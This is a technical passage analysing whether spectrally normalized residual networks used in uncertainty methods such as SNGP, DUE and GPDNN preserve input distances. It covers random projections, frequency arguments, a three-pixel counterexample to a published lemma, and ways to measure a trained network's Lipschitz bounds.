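### Projections before the Gaussian process

Some methods shrink the feature vector further before the output layer. GPDNN, a 2017 method by Bradshaw and colleagues, uses an extra layer to reduce the features to 25 numbers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues built DUE on GPDNN but removed this layer because it increases the risk of feature collapse, and placed the Gaussian process directly on the 640 pooled features. They acknowledge that the remaining downsampling operations are not bi-Lipschitz and leave the practical consequences to future work.

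Liu and colleagues' SNGP instead reduces Wide ResNet's features to 128 numbers by multiplying them by a random Gaussian matrix. It uses no projection for BERT, a language model.

| Method | Numbers given to the Gaussian process | Dimensions lost from a CIFAR-10 image, at least |
|---|---|---|
| DUE | 640 | 2,432 |
| SNGP | 128 | 2,944 |
| GPDNN | 25 | 3,047 |

lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.sngp* (2023), a third-party version of SNGP adapted from the DUE repository, shows the projection clearly. By default, the code draws a projection matrix with 128 rows once, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, and never trains it. This reduces distances to about 57 percent of their original size on average, but the reduction has little effect because layer normalization then rescales the result. The normalization also removes the mean and scale of the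 128 numbers, which leaves 126 dimensions. SNGP then computes 1,024 random cosine functions of the normalized numbers. This makes the vector longer, but two images with the same 128 numbers still get the same 1,024 values.

The theorem rules out a lower bound for all three methods but does not rank them. A shorter vector loses more directions, but those directions may matter little. Liu and colleagues report that SNGP's performance was not sensitive to the projection setting. The DUE experiments do not isolate the effect of GPDNN's 25 dimensions, because they compare GPDNN on VGG-19, a network without shortcuts, with GPDNN on a spectrally normalized Wide ResNet, which changes both the architecture and the normalization.

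### Random projections and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Both SNGP papers say that a network can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. This is a reply to the dimension argument, although the first paper appeared before the theorem of Smith and colleagues. The 2020 paper cites four works in support, and the 2022 version cites only one, a 2006 article by Blum on random projection. Since the 2022 paper no longer defends strict preservation, the reply is about approximate preservation for the data that matter.

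The main result behind random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For N points in any number of dimensions, it guarantees a linear map into k dimensions that changes every squared distance between them by at most a fraction ε, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For CIFAR-10's N = 50,000 training images and ε = 0.5, the numerator is 43.3 and the denominator is 0.0833, so 520 dimensions are enough to keep every distance between 71 and 122 percent of its original value. The original dimension does not appear in the formula, so the result would be the same for much larger images.

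The proof uses a random matrix with k rows, which multiplies the squared length of a difference by the average of k squared standard normal numbers. That average has mean 1 and, for k = 520, a standard deviation of 0.06. The chance that one pair changes by more than ε is at most 2/N². Since there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, the chance that at least one pair fails is below 1, so a suitable matrix must exist. With k of about 630, a single random matrix works for all pairs with at least 99 percent probability.

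A vector of 640 features can therefore approximately preserve these distances, and a sharper estimate extends this result to SNGP's 128 features. With a probability of at least 98 percent, a random projection into 128 dimensions keeps all 1.25 billion distances among 50,000 points between 59 and 148 percent of their original values. Unfamiliar images raise the required dimension only slightly, from 520 to 540 when 26,000 photographs of house numbers are added to the 50,000 points.

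However, the lemma applies only to points fixed before the matrix is drawn. Once the matrix is known, anyone can choose two inputs whose difference lies in its null space. Fixing every possible input in advance doesn't help, because with N = 256³⁰⁷², the number of possible CIFAR-10 images, the formula requires about 818,000 dimensions, far more than the image's 3,072.

In SNGP, even the training features do not strictly meet this condition. The lightning-uq-box code fixes the matrix from the start and by default trains the hidden layers through it, so the features depend on the matrix. This may do little harm in practice, but the probabilities above no longer apply.

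A larger gap is that the lemma is about random linear maps, while most of the reduction from 3,072 numbers to 640 happens in a trained network. A good map into 640 dimensions can exist without training finding it. In the opening example of feature collapse, a random projection of the plane onto a line would almost surely keep (1, 0) and (1, 10) apart, but a network that learns to use only the first coordinate maps them to the same point.

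### Images on a low-dimensional surface

Another possible defense is that real images do not fill the space of pixel values. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and photographs may lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. If they do, a network could keep all real images apart with far fewer than 3,072 features. Liu and colleagues define their distances on such a data manifold.

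A map to fewer dimensions can still preserve distances between inputs that lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and if it lies flat in three-dimensional space, dropping the vertical coordinate preserves every distance between its points. More generally, if the images form a smooth, closed and bounded manifold of dimension d, the argument behind Whitney's embedding theorem shows that almost every linear projection into 2d + 1 or more dimensions keeps its points distinct and has a positive lower bound on the ratio of projected to original distance. The 640 features of DUE would be enough for d up to 319, SNGP's 128 for d up to 63, and GPDNN's 25 for d up to 12. This result does not give the size of the lower bound and, like the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, applies to typical linear projections rather than trained networks.

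The more basic objection is that uncertainty estimates must work for inputs off the manifold. In the opening example, both training examples lie on the line v = 0, and the map f(u, v) = (u, 0) preserves distances along this line exactly. Its lower bound on the training manifold is therefore 1, the best possible value for a map that never stretches distances. Yet f maps the unfamiliar point (1, 10), which is off the line, to the same feature vector as a training example.

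Enlarging the manifold to include all natural photographs would cover the house numbers as well as the CIFAR-10 classes, but would still leave out images from a faulty sensor, random noise and deliberately altered pictures. Adding every image within some distance of a photograph would make the impossibility theorem apply again, because the set would contain a 3,072-dimensional ball however small the distance.

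The theorem still allows features to preserve selected differences, even between inputs off the manifold. A color image reduced to 8×8 pixels has only 192 numbers, so 640 features could in principle record all of them for every possible input, but SNGP's 128 features could not.

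## Distances that can survive downsampling

A network that cannot preserve every distance between images may still preserve the distances between blurred versions of them. Smith and colleagues propose that this is why spectrally normalized networks give useful uncertainty estimates without a guarantee of distance preservation. Low frequencies pass through decimation intact if a filter first removes everything above the Nyquist limit. The explanation still requires showing that residual blocks preserve differences in those frequencies.

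The architecture sets the cutoff. After two halvings, the last feature maps of Wide ResNet-28-10 can represent only the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each axis, about as much as an 8×8 thumbnail of the image shows. Let H be an ideal low-pass filter, which keeps everything below the cutoff and removes the rest. For a residual block f(x) = x + g(x) whose branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1, the theorem states

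(1 − α) |H(x) − H(y)| ≤ |H(f(x)) − H(f(y))|,

provided that low frequencies dominate the difference between x and y. If the bound held for every block, two images with different thumbnails would get different final feature maps.

### How each layer acts on frequencies

A convolution with circular padding cannot move content between frequencies, so one with norm 0.9 shrinks the low-frequency part of any difference between two inputs by at least a tenth. Zero padding makes this slightly inexact near the border. Batch normalization multiplies all frequencies of a channel by the same factor and adds a shift that cancels in the difference between two outputs.

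A branch made only of these layers would satisfy the theorem for every pair of inputs, whichever frequencies dominate. The low-frequency part of the branch's output would depend only on the low-frequency part of its input, so the original proof would also work for the filtered distances.

The ReLU moves content between frequencies. It turns the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1), whose average is 0, into (1, 0, 1, 0), whose average is ½. *DC is all you need* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024) derives this constant component along with new higher frequencies. A fast wave can also produce slower ones. In an example from *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020), a wave has 40 cycles in 100 samples, and the ReLU adds a component at 80 cycles, which appears at 20 because it is above the limit of 50. A high-frequency difference between two feature maps can therefore move into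 the low band and cancel a difference there.

To limit this leakage, Smith and colleagues write the ReLU as multiplication by a mask that is 1 where the signal is positive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two signals convolves their spectra, so the output at each frequency is a mixture of the input at all frequencies, weighted by the mask's spectrum.

A band of frequencies is called dominant if it contains at least as much total magnitude as any other band of the same width. Mixing cannot increase the content of a dominant band if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, because the result is an average over bands that contain no more than the dominant one. For example, suppose four frequencies have magnitudes 5, 2, 1 and 2, and mixing keeps half of each and sends a quarter to each neighbor, treating the first and last as neighbors. The magnitudes become 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the dominant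 one shrinks.

From this, Smith and colleagues conclude in their Lemma 2 that a ReLU never increases the low-frequency distance between two inputs whose difference is dominated by low frequencies. Together with the bounds on the convolutions, the lemma would limit the branch's low-frequency change to α times the low-frequency distance, and the factor 1 − α would follow.

### A counterexample with three pixels

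Lemma 2 is false. A spectrum consists of complex numbers, so contributions with opposite phases cancel, and the magnitude of a mixture is at most the mixture of the magnitudes. The printed proof treats the two as equal. It then relies on the ReLU having Lipschitz constant 1, which limits the total length of the actual mixture, but the mixture of magnitudes can be larger.

Take x = (2, 2, −0.9) and y = (0, 0, 0), with circular padding and a filter that keeps only the constant frequency. The ReLU changes x to (2, 2, 0) and leaves y unchanged. The mask is (1, 1, 0), and the magnitudes of its mixing weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which sum to 4/3 instead of 1.

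| Frequency | Difference before the ReLU | Mixture of magnitudes | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Each of the other two | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The constant frequency dominates before the ReLU, as the lemma requires, but its content grows from 3.1 to 4.0. Cancellation happens only at the other two frequencies. The full distance between the signals still shrinks, from 2.97 to 2.83.

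The theorem fails along with the lemma. Let the branch be a ReLU followed by a 1×1 convolution with weight −0.775, so that α = 0.775. The block then maps x to (0.45, 0.45, −0.9), whose average is zero, and maps y to zero. The two outputs are therefore identical after filtering, although under the theorem at least 22.5 percent of the low-frequency distance should remain. The ordinary bound on unfiltered distance still holds.

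A weaker bound needs no dominance condition. The branch outputs differ by at most α |x − y|, and filtering cannot lengthen that difference, so

|H(f(x)) − H(f(y))| ≥ |H(x) − H(y)| − α |x − y|.

The bound is positive only if low frequencies account for more than a fraction α of the distance. At α = 0.9, they must contribute more than 81 percent of the squared distance. Many pairs of photographs may meet this condition, since natural images have most of their power in low frequencies.

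It weakens quickly with depth, however. Each block can change the current difference by up to α times its length, and the length itself can grow by a factor of 1 + α per block. After twelve blocks, the bound becomes

|H(x) − H(y)| − ((1 + α)¹² − 1) |x − y|.

Even if the two inputs differ only in low frequencies, this is positive only for α below about 0.06. With two convolutions per branch, each convolution would need a norm of about 0.24 or less. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether networks with stronger branches preserve low-frequency distances.

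### Checks on trained networks

Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used Wide ResNet-28-10, with five training runs per setting. For the other two datasets, they used a much smaller ten-layer version, with 25 runs per setting. They set the spectral normalization coefficient to 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 3, 6 or 9, and also trained some networks without spectral normalization.

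They also moved batch normalization from the branches to between the blocks, because networks were hard to train when batch normalization's factors had to stay below 1. Unlike in the standard design, a coefficient below 1 therefore keeps α below 1 in these networks, barring errors in the estimated norms.

The first check was how often low frequencies dominate:

| Dataset | Share of inputs | Lowest average share at any layer and setting |
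|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80% | 18% |
| FashionMNIST | 86% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 17% |

In the small networks, the share was lowest right after the first layer or block. In Wide ResNet-28-10, it fell to 17–41 percent at the third to fifth positions measured, then rose to 69–95 percent at the last five. The argument requires dominance at every layer, so it would not cover most inputs even if Lemma 2 were true. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that dominance at the input does not carry over to later layers, and doubt that anyone could prove it does without further assumptions. They found that enforcing dominance with low-pass filters after every block greatly reduces accuracy.

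The percentages may not measure what the lemma requires. Smith and colleagues describe checking images and feature maps, but the lemma requires low frequencies to dominate the difference between two of them. Two photographs with mostly low-frequency content can differ only in fine detail, which is high-frequency.

The second check was whether each branch contracts low-frequency distances, which is what the theorem needs from it. Smith and colleagues compared pairs of images within a batch and counted how many passed:

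| Coefficient | MNIST, first block | FashionMNIST, second block | CIFAR-10, all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 61% | 85% | 100% |
| No normalization | 60% | 86% | 100% |

The MNIST results for the last four rows varied by about 30 percentage points between training runs, so the differences among those rows may mean little.

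At coefficients below 1, Smith and colleagues found no violation on any dataset. But the paper gives two versions of this test. One filters the branch's output, as the theorem requires. The other, in the description of the experiment, filters the images first and then tests whether |g(H(x)) − g(H(y))| is less than |H(x) − H(y)|. If the branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1, this inequality holds by definition for any two different filtered images. If they ran this version, the 100 percent in the first row was guaranteed and is not evidence about frequencies.

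The results at higher coefficients are informative under either version, because nothing forces those branches to contract. On CIFAR-10 every pair passed at every block, even without spectral normalization. This suggests that trained branches are much weaker on natural images than their ceilings allow, which helps explain why features need not collapse when the guarantee does not hold. But it is not evidence that spectral normalization helps, since the networks without it did equally well. Only the small networks show a possible benefit, and on MNIST only at coefficients below 1, which are lower than those used in practice.

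A pass also gives little information about how much distance remains, because a branch passes whether it cancels 1 percent or 99 percent of a low-frequency difference. And the pairs came from within one dataset, but uncertainty estimation depends on the distance between training images and unfamiliar ones.

During training on CIFAR-10, networks with high coefficients failed the test for some pairs early on but later passed it almost always. Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is one possible explanation if they used it. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that such a penalty reduced the growth of high-frequency energy about threefold in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. However, that result concerns which frequencies a network uses and does not show that the branches contract.

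### Evidence from other networks

In their 2022 paper on SNGP, Liu and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that residual networks approximately preserve distances on the low-frequency part of their input "under mild assumptions". They do not mention the gap in the proof. Their networks also lack the filters that the second half of the argument needs. Smith and colleagues blurred before every downsampling step, but standard Wide ResNets do not. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that a trained image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it could in principle have learned to. They also found that redundancy between channels helps networks tell oscillations apart, so a difference lost to aliasing in one channel may survive in another.

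Blurring improves accuracy, but this is not clear evidence for the frequency account either. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) attributes the gain to the averaging of neighboring activations and reports that the gain depends on which activation function comes before the blur.

The best independent support comes from networks with random weights. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, passed pairs of images through one random convolution with a ReLU and compared the cosine of the angle between them before and after. For photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the output cosine was close to the input cosine, and a fitted line had a slope of 0.97. But for pairs of unrelated noise images, the cosine rose from 0 to about 0.32, so the layer made them more alike.

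They attribute this to the large, nearly uniform patches in natural images. For black-and-white shapes, they prove that the layer changes the expected squared distance by at most twice the number of shared boundary pixels, which are those where the filter's window touches both shapes but does not lie entirely inside both. Take two squares of 100×100 pixels that overlap in a 50×50 corner, and a 3×3 filter. The squared distance is 15,000 and there are 400 boundary pixels, so the change is at most 800, or about 5 percent. For 16×16 squares that overlap in an 8×8 corner, which is closer to the scale of CIFAR-10, the change can be as much as a third.

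Large uniform patches have mostly low-frequency content, so this result fits the conclusion of Smith and colleagues, and it doesn't rely on their faulty lemma. But it covers only a single untrained layer. Nachum and colleagues note that the slight contraction builds up with each layer, and that subtracting the mean from the images, a routine step before training, makes the contraction stronger.

Training can also remove low-frequency differences. In *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, Wen and Jacot (2024) trained convolutional networks without shortcuts under a penalty on large weights. Their theory and experiments indicate that such networks keep only the few frequencies needed for the task, usually low ones. A network that reconstructed images of the digit 0 kept three components at the constant frequency and five at slightly higher frequencies in its middle layers. A digit classifier kept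 only constant frequencies, in six dimensions, which is enough to separate ten classes. Downsampling does little harm to such a network because the network has already discarded what downsampling would erase, a loss known in uncertainty estimation as feature collapse.

Wen and Jacot trace the classifier's preference for constant frequencies to its final global average pooling. Wide ResNet-28-10 ends in the same operation, which Smith and colleagues leave out of their argument. They choose the cutoff so that the last 8×8 feature map retains all frequencies below it, but pooling then keeps only the constant frequency of each channel, which is its average. A low-frequency difference therefore reaches the output layer only if an earlier layer has turned it into a difference between channel averages.

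Networks can convert high-frequency content into low-frequency content. In another experiment by Wen and Jacot, the images were smooth shapes multiplied by a fine repeating pattern, which put all their content at high frequencies. The trained network still encoded the shapes in low frequencies in its middle layers. An image difference that starts at high frequencies can therefore survive downsampling and reach the features.

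Tests that compare spectral normalization with another form of regularization could show whether it is responsible for any of this. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) makes such a comparison, with coefficients between 0.5 and 3. It measures how well feature space preserves the ranking of distances for the closest quarter of input pairs, without separating frequencies. It then estimates how far changes in this measure account for changes in the quality of the uncertainty estimates, adjusting for accuracy and depth. Spectral normalization changed distance preservation much more than the other regularizer did, but this makes it harder to tell whether an improvement comes from better-preserved distances or from some other effect of the normalization.

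## Measuring the bounds of a trained network

Several methods can estimate a trained network's bounds, and each errs in a known direction. The one-channel block in which batch normalization caused collapse is a useful test case because its true bounds are easy to find. The four layers of its branch have the factors 5, 0.5, 1 and −0.4. The block maps every positive input to 0 and leaves every negative input unchanged, because the first ReLU blocks negative values. Its true upper bound is therefore 1, and it has no positive lower bound.

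Someone who did not know this could try three measurements:

- Multiply the layer constants. The product 5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 1 is a ceiling on α, so the theorem puts the ratio of output distance to input distance between 0 and 2. This is correct, but the upper limit is twice the true value.
- Compute the block's derivative at a few inputs. It is 1 at −3 and 0 at 3.
- Compare pairs of inputs. The distance between −3 and −1 survives, and the distance between 1 and 3 disappears. If the sample happens to contain only negative inputs, every pair has a ratio of 1 and the block seems to preserve distances perfectly.

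| Measurement | Estimate of the upper bound L2 | Estimate of the lower bound L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct layer norms, combined by the theorem | never too low | never too high |
| Jacobian at sampled inputs | never too high | never too low |
| Distance ratios of sampled pairs | never too high | never too low |

Layer norms can therefore prove a bound but cannot disprove one. A Jacobian or sampled pair that violates a claimed bound disproves it, but finding no violation does not prove the bound without further argument.

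### Estimates from layer norms

The product of the layer norms usually overestimates how much a network can stretch distances, because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 2. Each layer has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but together the layers leave every vector unchanged, so their combined norm is 1.

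*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews the alternatives. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast for every large network is very unlikely to exist. Their method, SeqLip, tightens the product by checking how closely the direction each layer stretches most aligns with the next layer's. If these directions were random and independent, and the layers very wide, each transition between layers would lower the bound by a factor of π. For ten layers without shortcuts, the total would be π⁹, or about 30,000. Luo points out that the directions in real networks are not independent, so this figure only indicates how large the gap could be.

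Two other methods treat the network as a whole. LipSDP assumes only that the slope of each activation function stays within a fixed range (0 to 1 for a ReLU), and it solves an optimization problem to find an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that holds for all such functions. LipMIP represents the on or off state of each ReLU as an integer variable and finds the exact constant, but for two non-Euclidean norms. According to Delattre and colleagues, direct estimates of the whole network's constant do not scale to deep architectures.

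All these methods estimate the upper bound. The standard certificate for the lower bound of a residual block is 1 − α, which is much more sensitive to error in α. If the true α is 0.90 and an estimate is 20 percent too high, at 1.08, the upper bound rises only from 1.90 to 2.08, but 1 − α falls from 0.10 to −0.08 and no longer certifies a positive lower bound.

### Stretching and shrinking at one input

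The Jacobian at an input describes how a network transforms very small changes to that input. Its largest and smallest singular values are the greatest and least factors by which the network scales the size of such a change. Power iteration finds the largest without computing the full matrix, because automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by the Jacobian or its transpose. Finding all the singular values for 640 features takes 640 backward passes per image, one per feature, followed by a singular value decomposition.

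If we knew the Jacobian at every input, its largest singular value across all of them would equal the upper bound L2, because the network can't stretch any tiny step along the straight line between two inputs by more than this value.

Unlike the upper bound, the lower bound cannot be established from the network's Jacobians, even if they are known at every input, because distant inputs can still collapse together. For example, the map from a number t to the point (cos t, sin t) wraps a line around a circle. Its Jacobian has the singular value 1 everywhere, so it preserves the length of every tiny step, yet it sends t = 0 and t = 2π to the same point.

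The smallest factor for the complete Wide ResNet-28-10 is zero at every image because the network reduces its input to 640 features, so there is no need to measure it. Measuring the smallest factor makes more sense for a single block that keeps the dimension constant.

Luo also describes two ways to extend a measurement at one input to nearby inputs. Fast-Lip determines which ReLUs stay on, stay off or may switch within a given distance of the input, and bounds the gradient over all the possibilities. This gives a valid upper bound, but only within that distance. CLEVER samples gradients near the input, fits an extreme value distribution to the largest ones, and uses the endpoint of that distribution as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

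### Ratios over sampled pairs

The measurement that takes the least compute is to pass many images through the network and divide the feature distance of each pair by its image distance. One ratio below a claimed lower bound refutes the claim. If 20,000 independently drawn pairs, the number that *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* uses per test problem, include no violation, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 0.015 percent of pairs drawn the same way violate the bound. But a bi-Lipschitz bound must hold for all pairs, including those that no dataset contains.

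Sampling random pairs is also a poor way to detect collapse in high dimensions. For example, a map might keep 640 of 3,072 coordinates and erase the rest. A difference in a random direction is spread across all the coordinates, so the map keeps about √(640/3,072) = 46 percent of its length. Almost all sampled ratios would lie between 0.42 and 0.49, so the map would appear to shrink all distances by roughly the same moderate factor, even though it erases 2,432 directions completely.

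### The level-set search

To find worse pairs than random sampling does, Smith and colleagues start from an image x₀ and move away from it while trying to keep the features at a constant distance from those of x₀. They first add a small random perturbation, because the feature distance is zero at x₀ itself and its gradient gives no usable direction there. Then they repeat four steps:

1. Draw a random direction r of length 1.
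2. Compute the gradient q of the feature distance |f(x) − f(x₀)| with respect to the pixels of the current image x.
3. Remove the component of r along q, which gives s = r − (r·q / q·q) q.
4. Move x by ηs, where η is a small step size.

The feature distance grows fastest in the direction of the gradient. A small step perpendicular to the gradient leaves that distance almost unchanged, so x moves along a level set, the set of images at equal feature distance from x₀.

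The map f(u, v) = (u, 0.1v), whose lower bound is 0.1, illustrates the steps. Let x₀ be the origin, and suppose the first perturbation leads to (0.1, 0), where the feature distance is 0.1 and its gradient is (1, 0). If the random direction is (0.6, 0.8), removing its component along the gradient leaves (0, 0.8), and a step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.1, 0.08). This step increases the image distance from 0.1 to 0.128 but the feature distance only from 0.1 to 0.1003. The level set is an ellipse that passes through (0, 1), where the image distance is 1 and the feature distance is still 0.1, so a search that reached this point would find the true lower bound.

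The feature distance grew slightly in this example because a straight step leaves the curved level set. Such errors add up over iterations, and the algorithm doesn't correct them. Smaller steps reduce the error but require more iterations.

Smith and colleagues also turn the null-space steps of their constructive argument into a search, but it needs the full Jacobian and its singular vectors at every step, which they consider too much computation for large feature spaces. The level-set version needs only one gradient per step, but its goal is weaker because the features may change as long as their distance from f(x₀) does not.

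### Results on CIFAR-10

Smith and colleagues applied the search to their modified Wide ResNet-28-10. They let the random directions contain all frequencies, only high ones or only low ones. The final image distance was between 4.45 and 4.48 in every case, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.08 per color value in the network's input units. The average feature distances were:

| Coefficient | All frequencies | High frequencies | Low frequencies |
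|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| No normalization | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

With coefficients below 1, the features moved about a third farther than without spectral normalization. At c = 6, the value SNGP uses for this architecture, the difference was 0.04, within the reported margin of error of about 0.05.

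Even the larger difference is hard to interpret, because these are raw distances. Multiplying all of a network's features by 10 would make every entry in its row ten times as large without preserving any more information. Dividing by the typical feature distance between two test images would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't report that distance.

Comparisons within a row do not have this problem, and they go against the theory. If residual networks preserve low-frequency distances best, low-frequency changes should move the features more than high-frequency changes do. In every row, low-frequency changes moved the features about 30 percent less. Smith and colleagues conclude that the search finds images for which low frequencies stop dominating the differences in later layers, which breaks an assumption of their theorem. The three-pixel counterexample showed that the theorem can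 also fail when the assumption holds. The gap is just as large without spectral normalization, so something else probably causes it, perhaps early filters that detect edges and respond weakly to smooth changes in brightness.

Smith and colleagues inserted low-pass filters after every residual block and tested the network on 1,000 images. As predicted, they could still find high-frequency changes that barely changed the features, but could no longer find low-frequency ones. The low-frequency result supports the theory more, since a network that filters out high frequencies should be insensitive to them anyway, but a failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists. The filters also reduced accuracy too much to be a practical remedy.

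The search is weak because it is close to a random walk and does not look for the directions that the network shrinks most. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so n steps of length η end about η√n from the start. For example, 2,000 steps of length 0.1 would end about 4.47 from the start, which is the distance in the table. Removing one direction out of 3,072 barely changes this. Smith and colleagues do not report how far random noise of the same length moves the features, so it is unclear how much the projection in step 3 contributes.

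The resulting ratios are therefore far from the worst case. At c = 0.9, the feature distance is 20 percent of the image distance, or 14 percent for low-frequency changes. These ratios are far above the nominal lower bound for twelve blocks at this coefficient, 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the search does not contradict that bound. They are also far above the true lower bound, which is zero. A stronger search would hold the image distance fixed, reduce the feature distance by gradient descent and report the smallest ratio instead of the average.

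### How much of its ceiling a network uses

A ceiling on stretching says little about a trained network if the network stays far below it. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, tested this on a task that rewards steepness. Networks with one input and one output had to fit a function that equals x for negative x and x + 1 otherwise. A function with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot jump, so the best fit under a ceiling L climbs with slope L near zero. The spectrally normalized networks fell well short of that, on average over five runs:

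| Ceiling L | Share of the ceiling reached | Implied steepest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 68.9% | 6.9 |
| 50 | 32.5% | 16 |

At L = 50, six other published designs reached only 7 to 26 percent. The paper's design, which sets the bound of the whole network directly, reached 99.9 percent. In a second test, the target was the line y = 50x, which a network with a ceiling of 50 should in principle fit exactly. Spectrally normalized networks fit it only with a ceiling of about 100.

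These results fit the idea that the large ceilings in practical networks overstate how strongly their branches amplify. At c = 6, the nominal ceiling on α is 36, which a branch would probably not reach even if training favored strong amplification. But a branch can cause collapse by canceling the shortcut with α = 1, only 2.8 percent of that ceiling.

The tests give no reason to expect the same slack at c = 0.95, because the share rose as L fell and the nominal ceiling of 0.90 is well below the smallest L tested. The tests also used one-dimensional functions, which avoid most of the complications of image networks, such as overlapping convolution windows.

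### Sampled distance-awareness

Instead of comparing distances in feature space, one can check the uncertainty estimate itself. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2026), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, propose a score called sampled distance-awareness. For each test input x, they find the nearest training input τ and compute the gradient ∇u of the uncertainty u at x. The input passes if

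∇u(x) · (x − τ) ≥ 0,

meaning that a small step directly away from τ does not lower the uncertainty. The score is the share of inputs that pass. Ataei and colleagues present it as an empirical comparison between methods and not as a guarantee.

One of their tasks is to predict the position of a face in a photograph. They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 1,000, after reducing each image to between 2 and 200 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. With components computed directly from the pixels, the scores were:

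| Method | 2 numbers | 10 numbers | 50 numbers | 200 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 63% | 89% | 87% | 59% |
| DUE | 68% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian process without a network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble of one-layer spline networks | 57% | 57% | 50% | 38% |

A high score is not evidence against feature collapse. In the opening example, the map f(u, v) = (u, 0) gives the unfamiliar point (1, 10) the same features as the training point (1, 0). The uncertainty depends only on u, so it does not change with a step from (1, 0) toward (1, 10), which makes the product in the formula zero, and the point passes. A method with the same uncertainty everywhere would score 100 percent for the same reason. The paper's definition of distance-awareness requires a value above zero, but a point with a value of zero still counts toward its score.

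This may have inflated some of the perfect scores. An approximate Gaussian process in the same experiment scored 100 percent at every size from 5 to 200 numbers, but its prediction error stayed at 0.137 throughout, as if its output did not depend on its input. When every test input is far from the reference points, a Gaussian process returns its default prediction and a nearly constant variance. DUE's error did fall as the number of components rose from 2 to 50, so its scores are probably more meaningful.

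SNGP's low score at 200 numbers is not clear evidence of lost distances either. Its prediction error there was 0.207, well above the 0.137 of a model that apparently ignored its input, so it was probably poorly trained. The methods also use different reference points. DUE's score uses the distance to its own inducing points. SNGP has none, so Ataei and colleagues selected training inputs for it by clustering. Both methods used small fully connected networks, so the scores don't measure the effects of convolutions or pooling.

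### Few measurements of the published methods

There seem to be no published Jacobian singular values, and hardly any distance ratios, for SNGP, DUE or DDU as their inventors used them on images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the factors of individual batch normalization layers, but in networks with an ordinary output layer. Smith and colleagues changed the architecture to fit their theory. The 2026 study with 20,000 pairs per problem reports rank correlations, which measure how well the network preserves the order of distances but not how much it stretches or shrinks them.

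The closest match is a probe in *ConflictGuide* (2026), a paper on automated machine-learning research that uses SNGP as one of its test cases. For pairs of inputs from the same neighborhood, the probe computes the logarithm of the ratio of feature distance to input distance, using the features just before the Gaussian process. Comparing these logarithms between pairs avoids the scale problem in the level-set results, because they are all equal if the network multiplies all distances by the same factor. If they range from −2 to 1, the upper bound must be at least e³, or about 20, times the lower bound. *ConflictGuide* uses the probe to indicate how well the features support distance-aware uncertainty and does not try to estimate the bounds.

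Every such measurement also depends on the chosen distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a bi-Lipschitz constraint always refers to one fixed distance, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Liu and colleagues describe the mismatch between meaning and pixels as a ratio between distance in meaning and distance in pixels, which can differ from one pair of inputs to another. If the ratio varies widely, a network could preserve pixel distances well and still place an unfamiliar object close to the training data.

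### An audit of one block

Without measurements, we can still use the known errors to estimate how far off the ceilings might be. One example is a pre-activation block from the first group of Wide ResNet-28-10, with an identity shortcut and a branch containing two batch normalizations and two 3×3 convolutions. With c = 0.95, the nominal ceiling on α is 0.90.

Corrections for convolutions and batch normalization can both raise the ceiling on α. If spectral normalization estimates the convolutions' norms from the reshaped kernel, the factor of 3 enters twice and the ceiling rises to about 8.1. If the largest batch normalization factor in each layer is 12, the highest that van Amersfoort and colleagues observed, the ceiling rises by another factor of 144.

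| Assumption | Ceiling on α | Guaranteed lower bound | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Convolution norms up to 3 times the estimate | 8.1 | none | 9.1 |
| Also a factor of 12 in both batch normalizations | about 1,170 | none | about 1,170 |

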